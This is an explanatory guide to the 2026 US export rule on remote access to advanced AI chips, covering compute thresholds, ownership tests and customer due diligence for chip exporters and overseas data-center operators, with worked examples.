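# Customer due diligence for chip exporters and data-center operators under the 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

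## How US chip controls work and why rented computing fell outside them

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on commercial technology, put into force an interim final rule titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An interim final rule binds companies at once, while BIS takes public comments and may still revise it. The rule addresses a practice that earlier controls had barely restricted, in which a company in China that cannot buy the best American AI chips rents time on them in a data center in another country. Anyone who sends such chips to a data center needs a license if they know that it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that already has the chips also needs a license before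 it starts supplying such customers on that scale.

To comply, a seller must learn about people it never deals with. The trade calls this customer due diligence, which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do with the goods. BIS demands "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs). The checks must cover direct or indirect ownership by persons in the embargoed countries.

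The duty is nicknamed "know thy customer's customer" because a chip or server maker sells to a data-center operator, which then rents the machines out. Whether the sale needs a license now depends on who rents them. The rule also counts indirect access, so if the renter is a reseller, its customers can matter too. Banks already have this problem with clients that serve other clients. The advisory firm Stout describes "know-your-customer's-customer" programs for such relationships, which it rates as inherently higher risk because a bank has trouble seeing what happens further down the chain.

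### Licenses, and how they follow a chip abroad

When a chip export requires a license, the exporter must apply to BIS and can go ahead only if BIS approves. Its chances depend a good deal on the review policy BIS has announced for that type of application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses by default, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its facts. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS will also review applications under the new data-center control case by case. A seller that discovers a Chinese company at the end of the chain may therefore still be able to complete the deal, but it needs a license first.

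The license requirements are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply well beyond the US border. They cover the export of an item from the United States, its "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and its "in-country transfer", meaning a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Shipping a server from Singapore to Jakarta is a reexport, and handing it to another company within Singapore is an in-country transfer. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026), warns companies building data centers abroad that the controls may apply throughout a chip's life, including its use, storage and disposal. Under the EAR's foreign direct product rule, certain goods made abroad with US technology also count as controlled items, and the November rule keeps that provision's worldwide scope for AI chips. An operator in Malaysia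 that has never dealt with the US government may therefore have to apply to it for a license.

The EAR sort goods by classification number, with 3A090 covering AI chips and 4A090 covering the computers and servers that contain them. Equipment that contains a controlled chip but has its main classification elsewhere, such as encryption hardware under 5A002, carries the suffix ".z". BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that the term "advanced computing items" covers all of these. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the classifications include Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin families and AMD's MI350x. The new data-center control excludes high-bandwidth memory, which is also classified under 3A090.

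In the rule, BIS calls these chips "Super Intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

### Where a company is, and who owns it

Many export controls depend on the destination, so the EAR put countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. The chip controls treat Macau the same way.

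A control based only on destination is easy to get around, because a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore and take delivery there. BIS closed this gap, at least on paper, on November 17, 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company, wherever it operates, if that company or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement covers a cloud firm whose registration, staff and machines are all in Singapore if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai.

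In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was much broader than this test. It would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with countries sorted into tiers, and it added controls on the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The rule also moved the ownership test for the most powerful chips out of its old section of the EAR and into the new worldwide requirement. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law-firm alert, mentions protests from industry and US allies as background to that decision.

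But the text, including the ownership test, stayed on the books, and exporters began to ask whether the test had lapsed too. Some traders seem to have decided that it had. Tech Times reports that subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere obtained advanced chips, sometimes on the assumption that US controls did not apply. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington.

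BIS replied two days later with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said the license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms was still in force because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. In *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, Liu (2026) reported that lawyers largely agreed, calling the document more a clarification than a new curb. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, described more disagreement inside the administration over whether its own policy had opened a gap. BIS's reading of its own regulation is a better guide to the law than the press reports, which are more useful as evidence of how many people in the trade had been unsure of it.

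Until further notice, the guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using chips they already had. BIS did not define the term, as Baker McKenzie (2026) noted in an alert to clients in Japan. According to the same alert, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found just before the guidance came out that BIS had never completed the notice to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required. The AI Diffusion Rule was published but never enforced, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

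### Why renting was not exporting

The ownership test determines who may receive a chip. It did not cover companies that only used chips remotely, an exclusion that dates back to a letter BIS wrote in January 2009.

In an advisory opinion dated January 13, 2009, BIS answered a company that had asked how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, then fairly new businesses in which customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines over the internet. The EAR govern the shipping or transmission of goods, software and technology. BIS reasoned that a firm supplying computing capacity sends its customer none of these, so the service is not subject to the EAR. It therefore concluded that the provider has no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

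A provider that sent controlled software or nonpublic technical instructions to a customer was still exporting, and the usual export rules applied. A US person also needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Otherwise, export controls let a provider rent to anyone, though Treasury sanctions are a separate matter.

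The company also asked about computers sent abroad under a license exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them in person or over a network. It wanted to know whether the bar still applied once an operator had joined such a computer to a cloud. BIS decided that it did not where users drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell which user was on which machine. In 2009, then, BIS treated the difficulty of tracing users as a reason to drop a restriction on access, whereas the 2026 rule requires operators to trace them.

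BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). When a foreign customer runs a program on a US server without downloading it, the customer sends data and receives processed data, but no software is exported. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarized the position that December, counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services. None of this reasoning depended on how powerful the computer was, so it applied to a hall full of Blackwell chips as well as to a web server rented in 2009.

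In the summer of 2026, a seller needed a license to ship several thousand advanced chips to a Chinese AI developer in Shanghai. It also needed one to ship them to the developer's own subsidiary in Malaysia, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent was Chinese. But a Malaysian-owned data-center company could buy the same chips without a license, since Malaysia was not among the destinations that required one before the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS was not enforcing that rule. The company could then rent the chips to the Chinese developer over the internet, which was not an export under the 2009 opinion. This arrangement involves no forged documents or smuggling. It differs from diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or country for which BIS has not authorized it, because the chips stay in the building they were sold to.

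According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), before November US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have needed a license. That is probably right in general, but it may not cover every past deal, because the new rule includes BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

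Before November, BIS could restrict remote users only by writing conditions into the license for a chip shipment, when one was required. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the January 2026 licensing policy did this by placing restrictions on renting the licensed hardware to remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or with an ultimate parent there. The Malaysian company in the example had no license, so BIS could not impose such conditions on it.

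Many people in Washington concluded that BIS lacked the legal power to go further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in addition to exports, reexports and transfers. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes the bill as a direct response to concerns that Chinese entities were using offshore data centers to evade the chip controls.

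In the November rule, BIS attached the license requirement to the chip instead of declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A company may not export, reexport or transfer a chip without a license when it knows that the chip will serve restricted customers on a large scale. The rule also covers operators that already own their chips, because changing a chip from a permitted use to a restricted one counts as a transfer. Wiley therefore reads the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. For instance, renting below the rule's computing threshold does not trigger the new control.

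### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated Sunday, November 15. The text went on public display on November 16, and the rule was published and took effect on November 19. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked the rule to scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing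 loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

The rule's data-center control requires a license when advanced chips will give restricted customers a significant volume of computing power, with an exception for commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops and social media. A second license requirement covers all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the seller files reports. For chip factories and packagers, BIS has reduced the ways to rebut a presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled data-center chip. The rule also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR. Data centers that were already supplying restricted customers on a large scale before publication have 90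 days from November 19 to obtain a license if they want to continue, or else "face future export restrictions".

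## When a data center's customers trigger a license requirement

The rule's data-center control is a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR § 744.24. It is an end-use control, so whether a license is required depends on how the buyer will use the item and for whom. A company may not export, reexport or transfer advanced chips without a license if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that supplies significant compute to a restricted customer. A restricted customer is a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Significant compute means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure the EAR already used to rate chips.

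### The chips, the data center and the customer

The control covers chips, servers, and the software and technology that go with them, according to Morrison Foerster. In the EAR, "technology" means technical information, so sending controlled documents to such a data center can require a license, just as shipping a server can. The exclusion of high-bandwidth memory probably makes little difference to data centers, which buy it already packaged with the chip.

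Whether a shipment needs a license depends partly on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Suppose a server maker ships to an operator in March with no sign of any Chinese tenant, and the operator signs one in June. The March shipment did not need a license under § 744.24, but a July shipment does if the server maker has heard about the tenant by then and the tenant is large enough. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for some goods already on their way when the rule took effect.

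The license requirement can apply to a data center anywhere abroad, in Norway as much as in Malaysia, because the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the phrase "wherever located". It apparently does not apply to a data center in the United States, because a domestic delivery is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

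A seller generally needs a license for new shipments to Malaysia and the other four countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, regardless of who the tenants are. In those countries, § 744.24 matters mainly for chips already in place and for American cloud companies, which are exempt from the five-country requirement but not from the data-center control.

The customer's access may be "direct or indirect", which includes access through resellers. If a Japanese operator rents 2,000 chips to a broker in Singapore, and the broker rents them to a developer in Hangzhou, the developer has indirect access. BIS also covers computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted customer. The word "for" seems to cover cases where the customer never logs in. For example, a Singaporean contractor might rent the chips in its own name, train a model to the Hangzhou developer's order and hand over the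 result.

The test applies to companies, so a user's nationality or location does not determine whether the customer is restricted. A German carmaker can let its engineers in Shanghai log in to a cluster in Norway without becoming a restricted customer. A Berlin subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is a restricted customer even if all its employees are German.

The license requirement applies to chips destined for a data center that will serve restricted customers on this scale. Read literally, it covers even the chips in that data center that no restricted customer will use. If an operator has one large Chinese tenant, its next 10,000 chips might need a license even if they are all meant for Japanese banks. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest, and this reading would be a strong reason to do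 so.

### How many chips make 12,000,000

The EAR's technical notes to 3A090 define a chip's TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles the figure because the industry counts this as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the input numbers in bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the formula's highest result counts.

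Data sheets often give a faster speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The technical notes use the slower "dense" speed. For Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip often used for comparison, the data sheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed is half as high but is multiplied by 16, so the TPP is the same.

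The threshold applies to aggregate TPP. Under the EAR text shown in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, license applicants calculate this by adding up the TPP of each chip. That instruction also refers to the AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas, so it may have been removed when BIS rescinded that rule, but simple addition is still the natural method. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a restricted customer can rent up to 757 of them without exceeding the 12,000,000 threshold. That many chips fill about 95 standard servers and draw roughly a megawatt at full load, which is small for a modern AI data center.

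Newer equipment reaches the threshold much sooner. Nvidia now sells its top chips in racks of 72 that work as one machine, and its published speeds give these totals:

| Equipment | Dense speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Most that fits under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 757 chips |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (Blackwell) | 360,000 at 8 bits | 2,880,000 | 4 racks |
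| GB300 NVL72 rack (Blackwell Ultra) | about 1,080,000 at 4 bits | about 4,320,000 | 2 racks |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, using Nvidia's training speed | 2,520,000 at 4 bits | 10,080,000 | 1 rack |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, using Nvidia's inference speed | 3,600,000 at 4 bits | 14,400,000 | none |

The last two rows describe the same rack. Nvidia announced it in January 2026 with two 4-bit speeds, one for training models and a higher one for inference (running finished models). If the higher speed applies, a single rack exceeds the threshold. An exporter would want Nvidia or BIS to confirm which speed applies before relying on the lower one.

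BIS says it aimed at a level of computing power that companies can use for "training or running of advanced SI models", and a rough calculation supports this. A customer that rents 757 H100s for a year and gets 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under 10²⁵, the amount of training computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The leading laboratories now use far more, but a customer just under the licensing threshold could still train a substantial model.

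TPP measures speed, so the threshold by itself doesn't depend on how long a tenant uses the chips. A tenant that uses 700 H100s for three years stays below it, while one that uses 800 for a weekend exceeds it, even though the first does far more computing.

The new control has a threshold that existing controls on chip sales to the same customers lack, although BIS describes it as "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary cannot receive even one advanced chip unless the seller has a license, but it can rent 757 H100s without triggering § 744.24. The AI Diffusion Rule also had an allowance for small buyers, though not for restricted customers. It would have let most other companies receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

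### Three tenants in Japan

Suppose a Japanese-owned operator is filling a data center in Osaka with 3,000 H100s and has a second site in Fukuoka. Japan is not one of the five high-risk countries, so whether the operator's supplier needs a license depends on the operator's customers. Each example below assumes that the customer described is the only restricted one.

A game studio headquartered in Chengdu wants 600 chips in Osaka. Its total is 600 × 15,832, or 9,499,200, which is below the threshold, so neither the supplier nor the operator needs a license under § 744.24, even though the tenant is Chinese.

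The second tenant is a software company in Kuala Lumpur whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. It wants to use 1,000 chips, which have a combined total processing performance of 15,832,000. If the supplier knows about the deal before shipping the chips, it needs a license to ship them. If the chips are already running in Osaka, the operator needs a license before giving the tenant access.

A developer in Shanghai uses 500 chips in Osaka and 400 in Fukuoka. The two sites supply total processing performance of 7,916,000 and 6,332,800. Each figure is well under the threshold, but the combined 14,248,800 is over it. Whether the operator needs a license depends on whether the sites are "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked when a network lets them work "as a unified whole", sharing capacity, spreading jobs between sites and copying data from one to another.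 A digital connection can be enough. If the operator runs Osaka and Fukuoka as one pool and moves jobs between them, the chips count together and it needs a license. If the sites have separate systems and share only a billing department, they probably count separately.

This provision keeps an operator from avoiding the control by spreading a large tenant over several buildings, but a tenant could still split its rentals between operators. The Shanghai developer could rent 500 chips from one company in Osaka and 400 from an unrelated one in Fukuoka, then connect them with its own software. Neither operator would necessarily know about the other. It is harder to say whether the tenant's software makes the sites "linked", and Morrison Foerster lists the mechanics of aggregation among the main subjects that companies should consider addressing in comments to BIS.

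It is also unclear whether to combine the computing power of restricted customers that share a building. Suppose the Chengdu studio has its 600 chips in Osaka and an unrelated Beijing company has 300 there. Each is below the threshold, but together they also reach 14,248,800. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Wiley's summary uses the singular. Morrison Foerster uses the plural and describes the control as applying when access exceeds the threshold "at a single data center". The plural suggests adding customers together, rather than counting each one separately as the singular suggests. Adding them together is safer for an operator, but it may then have to turn away a small Chinese tenant because another restricted customer in the building is large.

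### When the use changes after the sale

A seller can do everything right and its chips may still end up serving a restricted customer. The operator may lose its Japanese tenants and replace them with Chinese ones, or a tenant below the threshold may grow. If the Chengdu studio goes from 600 H100s to 800, its total rises to 12,665,600 TPP. A hardware upgrade can have the same effect without adding chips, since 600 Blackwell chips at 40,000 TPP each come to 24,000,000 TPP.

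In these cases BIS places the duty on the owner or operator of the data center, or on any other party making the transfer. Because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer, a new tenant can make a license necessary even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner.

According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale. Export controls follow the item, so the requirement does not end when a data center changes hands. An investment fund that buys a data center from its builder, or a bank that takes one over when a borrower defaults, needs a license before it supplies a restricted customer above the threshold, even if it has never dealt with Nvidia.

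BIS cannot easily inspect a data center owned by a foreign fund, but it can cut off the fund's future chip supply, which is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every few years. BIS says it will consider imposing temporary export bans on foreign companies involved in evading the rule and adding them to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that exporters generally cannot supply without a license.

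Foreign manufacturers also cannot use the EAR's *de minimis* exemption to avoid these controls. The exemption usually places a product made abroad outside the regulations if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. For example, a Korean company's $10 million computing system containing $2 million of controlled American chips would ordinarily be exempt, because the chips make up only 20 percent of its value.

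That calculation is unavailable under § 744.24. Morrison Foerster describes the control as a "see-through" provision, meaning that US-origin chips remain subject to it even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign product or mixes them with foreign equipment. A company cannot rely on the *de minimis* provisions when there is knowledge of the prohibited use "at any point in the supply chain". The Korean company therefore has to ask about the tenants as an American company would. This may make no practical difference for most of Nvidia's chips, because they are made in Taiwan and the foreign direct product rule brings them under the EAR without any calculation of American content.

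### The exception for recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which product, video or advertisement a person is most likely to click on and arranges a page or feed accordingly. Large online shops and social networks run these systems constantly, often on the same chips that others use to train language models. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because, in its view, "these functions do not pose the same national security threat".

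BIS's reasoning is about what the chips are used for, so a company's line of business alone does not qualify it for the exception. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, ranks videos for its users and also trains the Doubao language models. If it rented 5,000 H100s abroad, the operator could rely on the exception if the chips ranked videos but would need a license if they trained Doubao.

A seller that wants to rely on the exception must therefore learn what the tenant's model produces, whether a commercial service uses the output, and whether the tenant will use the chips for anything else. For example, demand for recommendations falls at night, and a tenant could use the idle chips to train a language model. A description of the daytime workload, even if accurate, would then mislead the seller about what the chips are for.

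Some workloads are hard to classify even when the tenant is open about them. Engineers now build some recommenders with the same basic design as language models. An online shop may also have a chatbot that suggests products but can answer chemistry questions too. The shop would call this a recommender, but BIS might reasonably disagree, since the underlying model can do much more than recommend products.

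Mixed use also raises the question of which chips count toward the total. Take a tenant with 1,000 H100s that devotes 600 to ranking products and 400 to a language model. If the exempt ranking work is excluded, the remaining 400 chips come to 6,332,800 and the operator needs no license. If every chip the tenant rents still counts, the total is 15,832,000 and the operator needs one. A seller would need to know the split and whether the tenant can change it without asking anyone. The tenant could move 400 more chips from ranking to language-model training with a few commands, and that change of use would require a license.

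### What happens above the threshold

BIS reviews license applications for deals above the threshold case by case, and its January 2026 policy on sales of certain less powerful chips to China gives some idea of what it may ask for. The policy's conditions, published in the Federal Register, include limiting shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of those to customers in the United States. The company receiving the chips must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The know-your-customer condition would suit a data center in Osaka better than the shipment limit, which was written for hardware going to China. An operator that already has such procedures would presumably have a stronger application.

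The January policy left Nvidia's Blackwell chips under a presumption of denial for China. Section 744.24 has no such presumption, whichever advanced chips the data center uses. On paper, a developer in Shanghai therefore has a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in Osaka than of importing them.

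## What a chip exporter must find out before it sells

In the summary at the front of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that companies "are required" to perform "robust due diligence" as part of complying with the new control. The summary belongs to the preamble, which explains the regulation but does not change the law. Only the amendments printed after the preamble enter the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Morrison Foerster, the main amendment, § 744.24, makes the license requirement depend on what the seller knows. A failure to investigate does not appear to be a violation by itself. For example, a server maker that asks its customer nothing and happens to ship to a data center used by Japanese banks has probably not broken § 744.24.

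The demand still has legal force because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, not just certainty (Robinson 2026, *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips*). BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it knows or willfully avoids learning more. Suppose the same server maker hears that its customer is about to sign a large Chinese tenant, and tells its sales staff not to ask about it. If the tenant then moves in, BIS can argue that the server maker knew, needed a license and shipped without one. A seller that asked, got plausible documents and was deceived has a much better defense.

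According to Robinson, BIS also expects shippers to collect each data center's own checks on who owns its customers. If a data center will not or cannot supply them, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the shipper has knowledge unless the shipper resolves the flag. Normally BIS would have to find evidence of what a shipper knew, such as an email from a salesman, but here it can rely largely on the checks missing from the shipper's file. The rule amends part 732 of the EAR, which contains BIS's list of red flags, so the new one may well be in the regulations. Even if it is not, it comes close in practice to a duty to ask for the checks.

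### Ownership, control and the ultimate parent

It is less clear what the seller should look for. The license requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but the summary is much broader, covering "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a D:5 country or Macau.

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore has a Singaporean majority owner, and a Shanghai investment fund holds 30 percent. The company does not seem to be a restricted customer, because its headquarters and its ultimate parent are both in Singapore, but a seller following the summary would have to find the fund. If one person living in Beijing instead owned the whole company directly, it would have no parent company. Read literally, the license test would not cover it, even though someone in China controlled it.

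A seller has to trace a customer's owners to identify its ultimate parent, and doing so can also turn up reasons for suspicion. A seller that finds the Beijing owner should ask who will use the chips, because a company with such an owner would make a convenient front. But if the answers are satisfactory, the ownership alone does not seem to create a license requirement under § 744.24.

The word "any" is also a problem, because the summary gives no minimum stake. A listed Japanese operator may have thousands of shareholders in Hong Kong, some with only a hundred shares, and BIS is very unlikely to want exporters to trace them.

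A separate BIS rule, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, extended the Entity List and some similar lists to foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. According to Paul Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*, a company that knows its foreign customer has a listed owner must determine the percentage or obtain a license before proceeding, unless a license exception applies. The government's screening list doesn't name most of these affiliates, so searching for the customer's name is not enough. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* explains that it is also a red flag if a listed party holds a significant minority stake in the customer or shares a board member with it. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. In August 2026, Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule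 Expands Export Control Risks* advised companies to prepare for its return that November. A seller should confirm the rule's current status before treating a listed owner's 50 percent stake as harmless.

### What counts as a red flag

BIS has published "Know Your Customer" guidance in the EAR for decades. In it, BIS asks a company to look for anything abnormal in the information it receives in the ordinary course of business. If the company sees a red flag, it must inquire about the use, the user and the destination. It may go ahead if the answers explain the problem. Otherwise it should drop the deal or take the matter to BIS and wait. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. What one employee knows can count as the knowledge of the whole firm.

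Under the same guidance, an exporter has no duty to verify what its customer tells it unless there is a red flag or the EAR expressly require it to.

That limit matters to a dispute over Nvidia. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on export controls. Some of his supporters insisted that Nvidia could not have known its customers were passing chips to China. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, replied that the law requires companies to ask questions, verify the answers and avoid deals that seem suspicious. That is correct once a red flag appears, but before the November rule sellers did not have to do all this for every customer, because BIS's own guidance let them rely on a customer's word when there were no red flags. Whether Nvidia had red flags in front of it is a question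 of fact that the regulations can't settle.

Many of the general red flags on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list are common sense, such as a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, offers cash for an expensive item, or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. Others are more specialized. One applies when a buyer orders enough of certain military or satellite parts to service a hundred machines, but the seller knows that the country has only two. Another applies when the facts suggest that such goods may go on to a D:5 country.

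A seller should check whether a customer can run the chips it orders. Three thousand H100s draw roughly four megawatts at full load, so a building with a one-megawatt electricity supply can't run them all, and the seller should ask where the rest are going. In its May 2025 guidance on the diversion of advanced chips, BIS treats it as a red flag if a data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to operate what it has ordered. BIS also tells exporters to look into a new customer's ownership and date of incorporation. A company founded after the first chip controls, in October 2022, may have been set up to get around them, though it may also be an ordinary startup in a booming industry.

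BIS published a second document that month, on training AI models. Robinson quotes lawyers at Baker McKenzie who read it as a warning that providing companies in the D:5 countries or Macau with computing power for training could trigger the EAR's catch-all controls, which cover uses such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. Those controls have no computing threshold. A tenant with 300 chips is far below the threshold in § 744.24, but a seller that learns the tenant is designing missiles must still consider whether it needs a license before going ahead.

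### One sale, from chip maker to tenant

In the earlier example of an order for 3,000 H100s in Osaka, a chip maker in California sells the chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds them into machines for the Japanese-owned data center. The operator plans to rent 1,000 of the chips, enough to exceed the threshold, to a reseller in Singapore, which will rent them to the software company in Kuala Lumpur whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. At the start, the chip maker knows only the server maker. The definition of knowledge does not depend on any particular form, and the documents below are the ones companies ordinarily use to establish such facts.

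The chip maker must first find out who owns the server maker. This check comes from the 2023 ownership test, which also depends on what the seller knows at the time of export, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* explains. After BIS restated that test in May 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advised exporters to include parent companies and headquarters in their screening before shipment. A listed company's annual report usually gives this information. A private company can supply an extract from the business registry, its register of shareholders and a chart of the group up to the ultimate parent.

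The chip maker must then ask where the servers are going. The server maker might answer with a purchase order that names the Osaka data center, together with a signed end-user statement. If the server maker is building for stock and has no buyer yet, the chip maker can still sell, with a contract that obliges the server maker to check the eventual buyer and report back. If the server maker has a buyer but refuses to name it, the chip maker should hold the order.

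When the server maker ships from Taiwan to Osaka, it is reexporting the chips and has its own duty under the EAR. It should first check who owns the operator, because a Chinese parent has worse consequences than a Chinese tenant. The ownership test has no threshold, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said it would presume denial for exports to companies with a headquarters or parent in a D:5 country, even when the user is located elsewhere. A Chinese tenant leads only to case-by-case review.

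Next, the server maker needs to establish whether the data center is real and can run 3,000 chips, using a lease, an electricity contract and perhaps a site visit. It also needs to know about the operator's other sites and how the operator connects them, because linked data centers count together. Finally, it needs the operator's own ownership checks on its tenants. These should give each tenant's headquarters, ultimate parent and maximum amount of computing power, because the server maker can't apply the threshold without all three.

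An operator may object that its contracts keep customers' names confidential. It could offer a list with the names removed, or have an outside auditor confirm the totals. Either would be far better than a refusal, but BIS may or may not accept it as resolving the red flag. A cautious server maker would insist on at least the largest tenants' names, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

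The reseller is harder to check because the server maker has no contract with it and has to work through the operator. Suppose the operator sends a registry extract showing that the reseller is a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners. The extract establishes who the reseller is, but not who will use the chips. The operator therefore needs the reseller's customer list, or at least a certified statement of every customer's headquarters and parent, and a contract that requires the reseller to report any change. BIS had already begun to extend checks down the supply chain in this way with the know-your-customer condition in its January 2026 policy, which covers the recipients' own customers and end users, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

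If the reseller won't name its customers, the operator can limit how many chips it rents to the reseller. Suppose the operator sets a cap of 700 H100s across all its linked sites and has no other restricted customers. Even if one company in Shenzhen ends up with all 700, the total stays below the threshold. The server maker could ask for that cap in writing and ship on that basis. This seems reasonable, though the operator would have to enforce the cap after the servers arrive.

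The last link is the software company in Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian registry might show that it belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, where public records generally do not name shareholders. Someone then has to get the holding company's own register of members, or a group chart certified by an officer, and trace the ownership to Shenzhen. If the tenant will not provide either document, nobody in the chain can say where its ultimate parent is. The operator should then keep the tenant out of the data center, or treat it as a restricted customer and keep it below the threshold.

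A tenant with no Chinese owners may still be working for a Chinese-owned company. Robinson reports that the preamble gives three examples of a customer using a data center on behalf of a D:5 company: it trains models for that company, takes part in the company's training, or provides models to it. The seller must therefore ask what the tenant will do with the chips and who will receive the results. The best evidence is the tenant's contract with its client. Often the seller will get only a signed statement of purpose, which is reliable only if the tenant is honest. The seller should not accept that statement alone from a ten-person consultancy that wants a thousand chips and cannot name a client.

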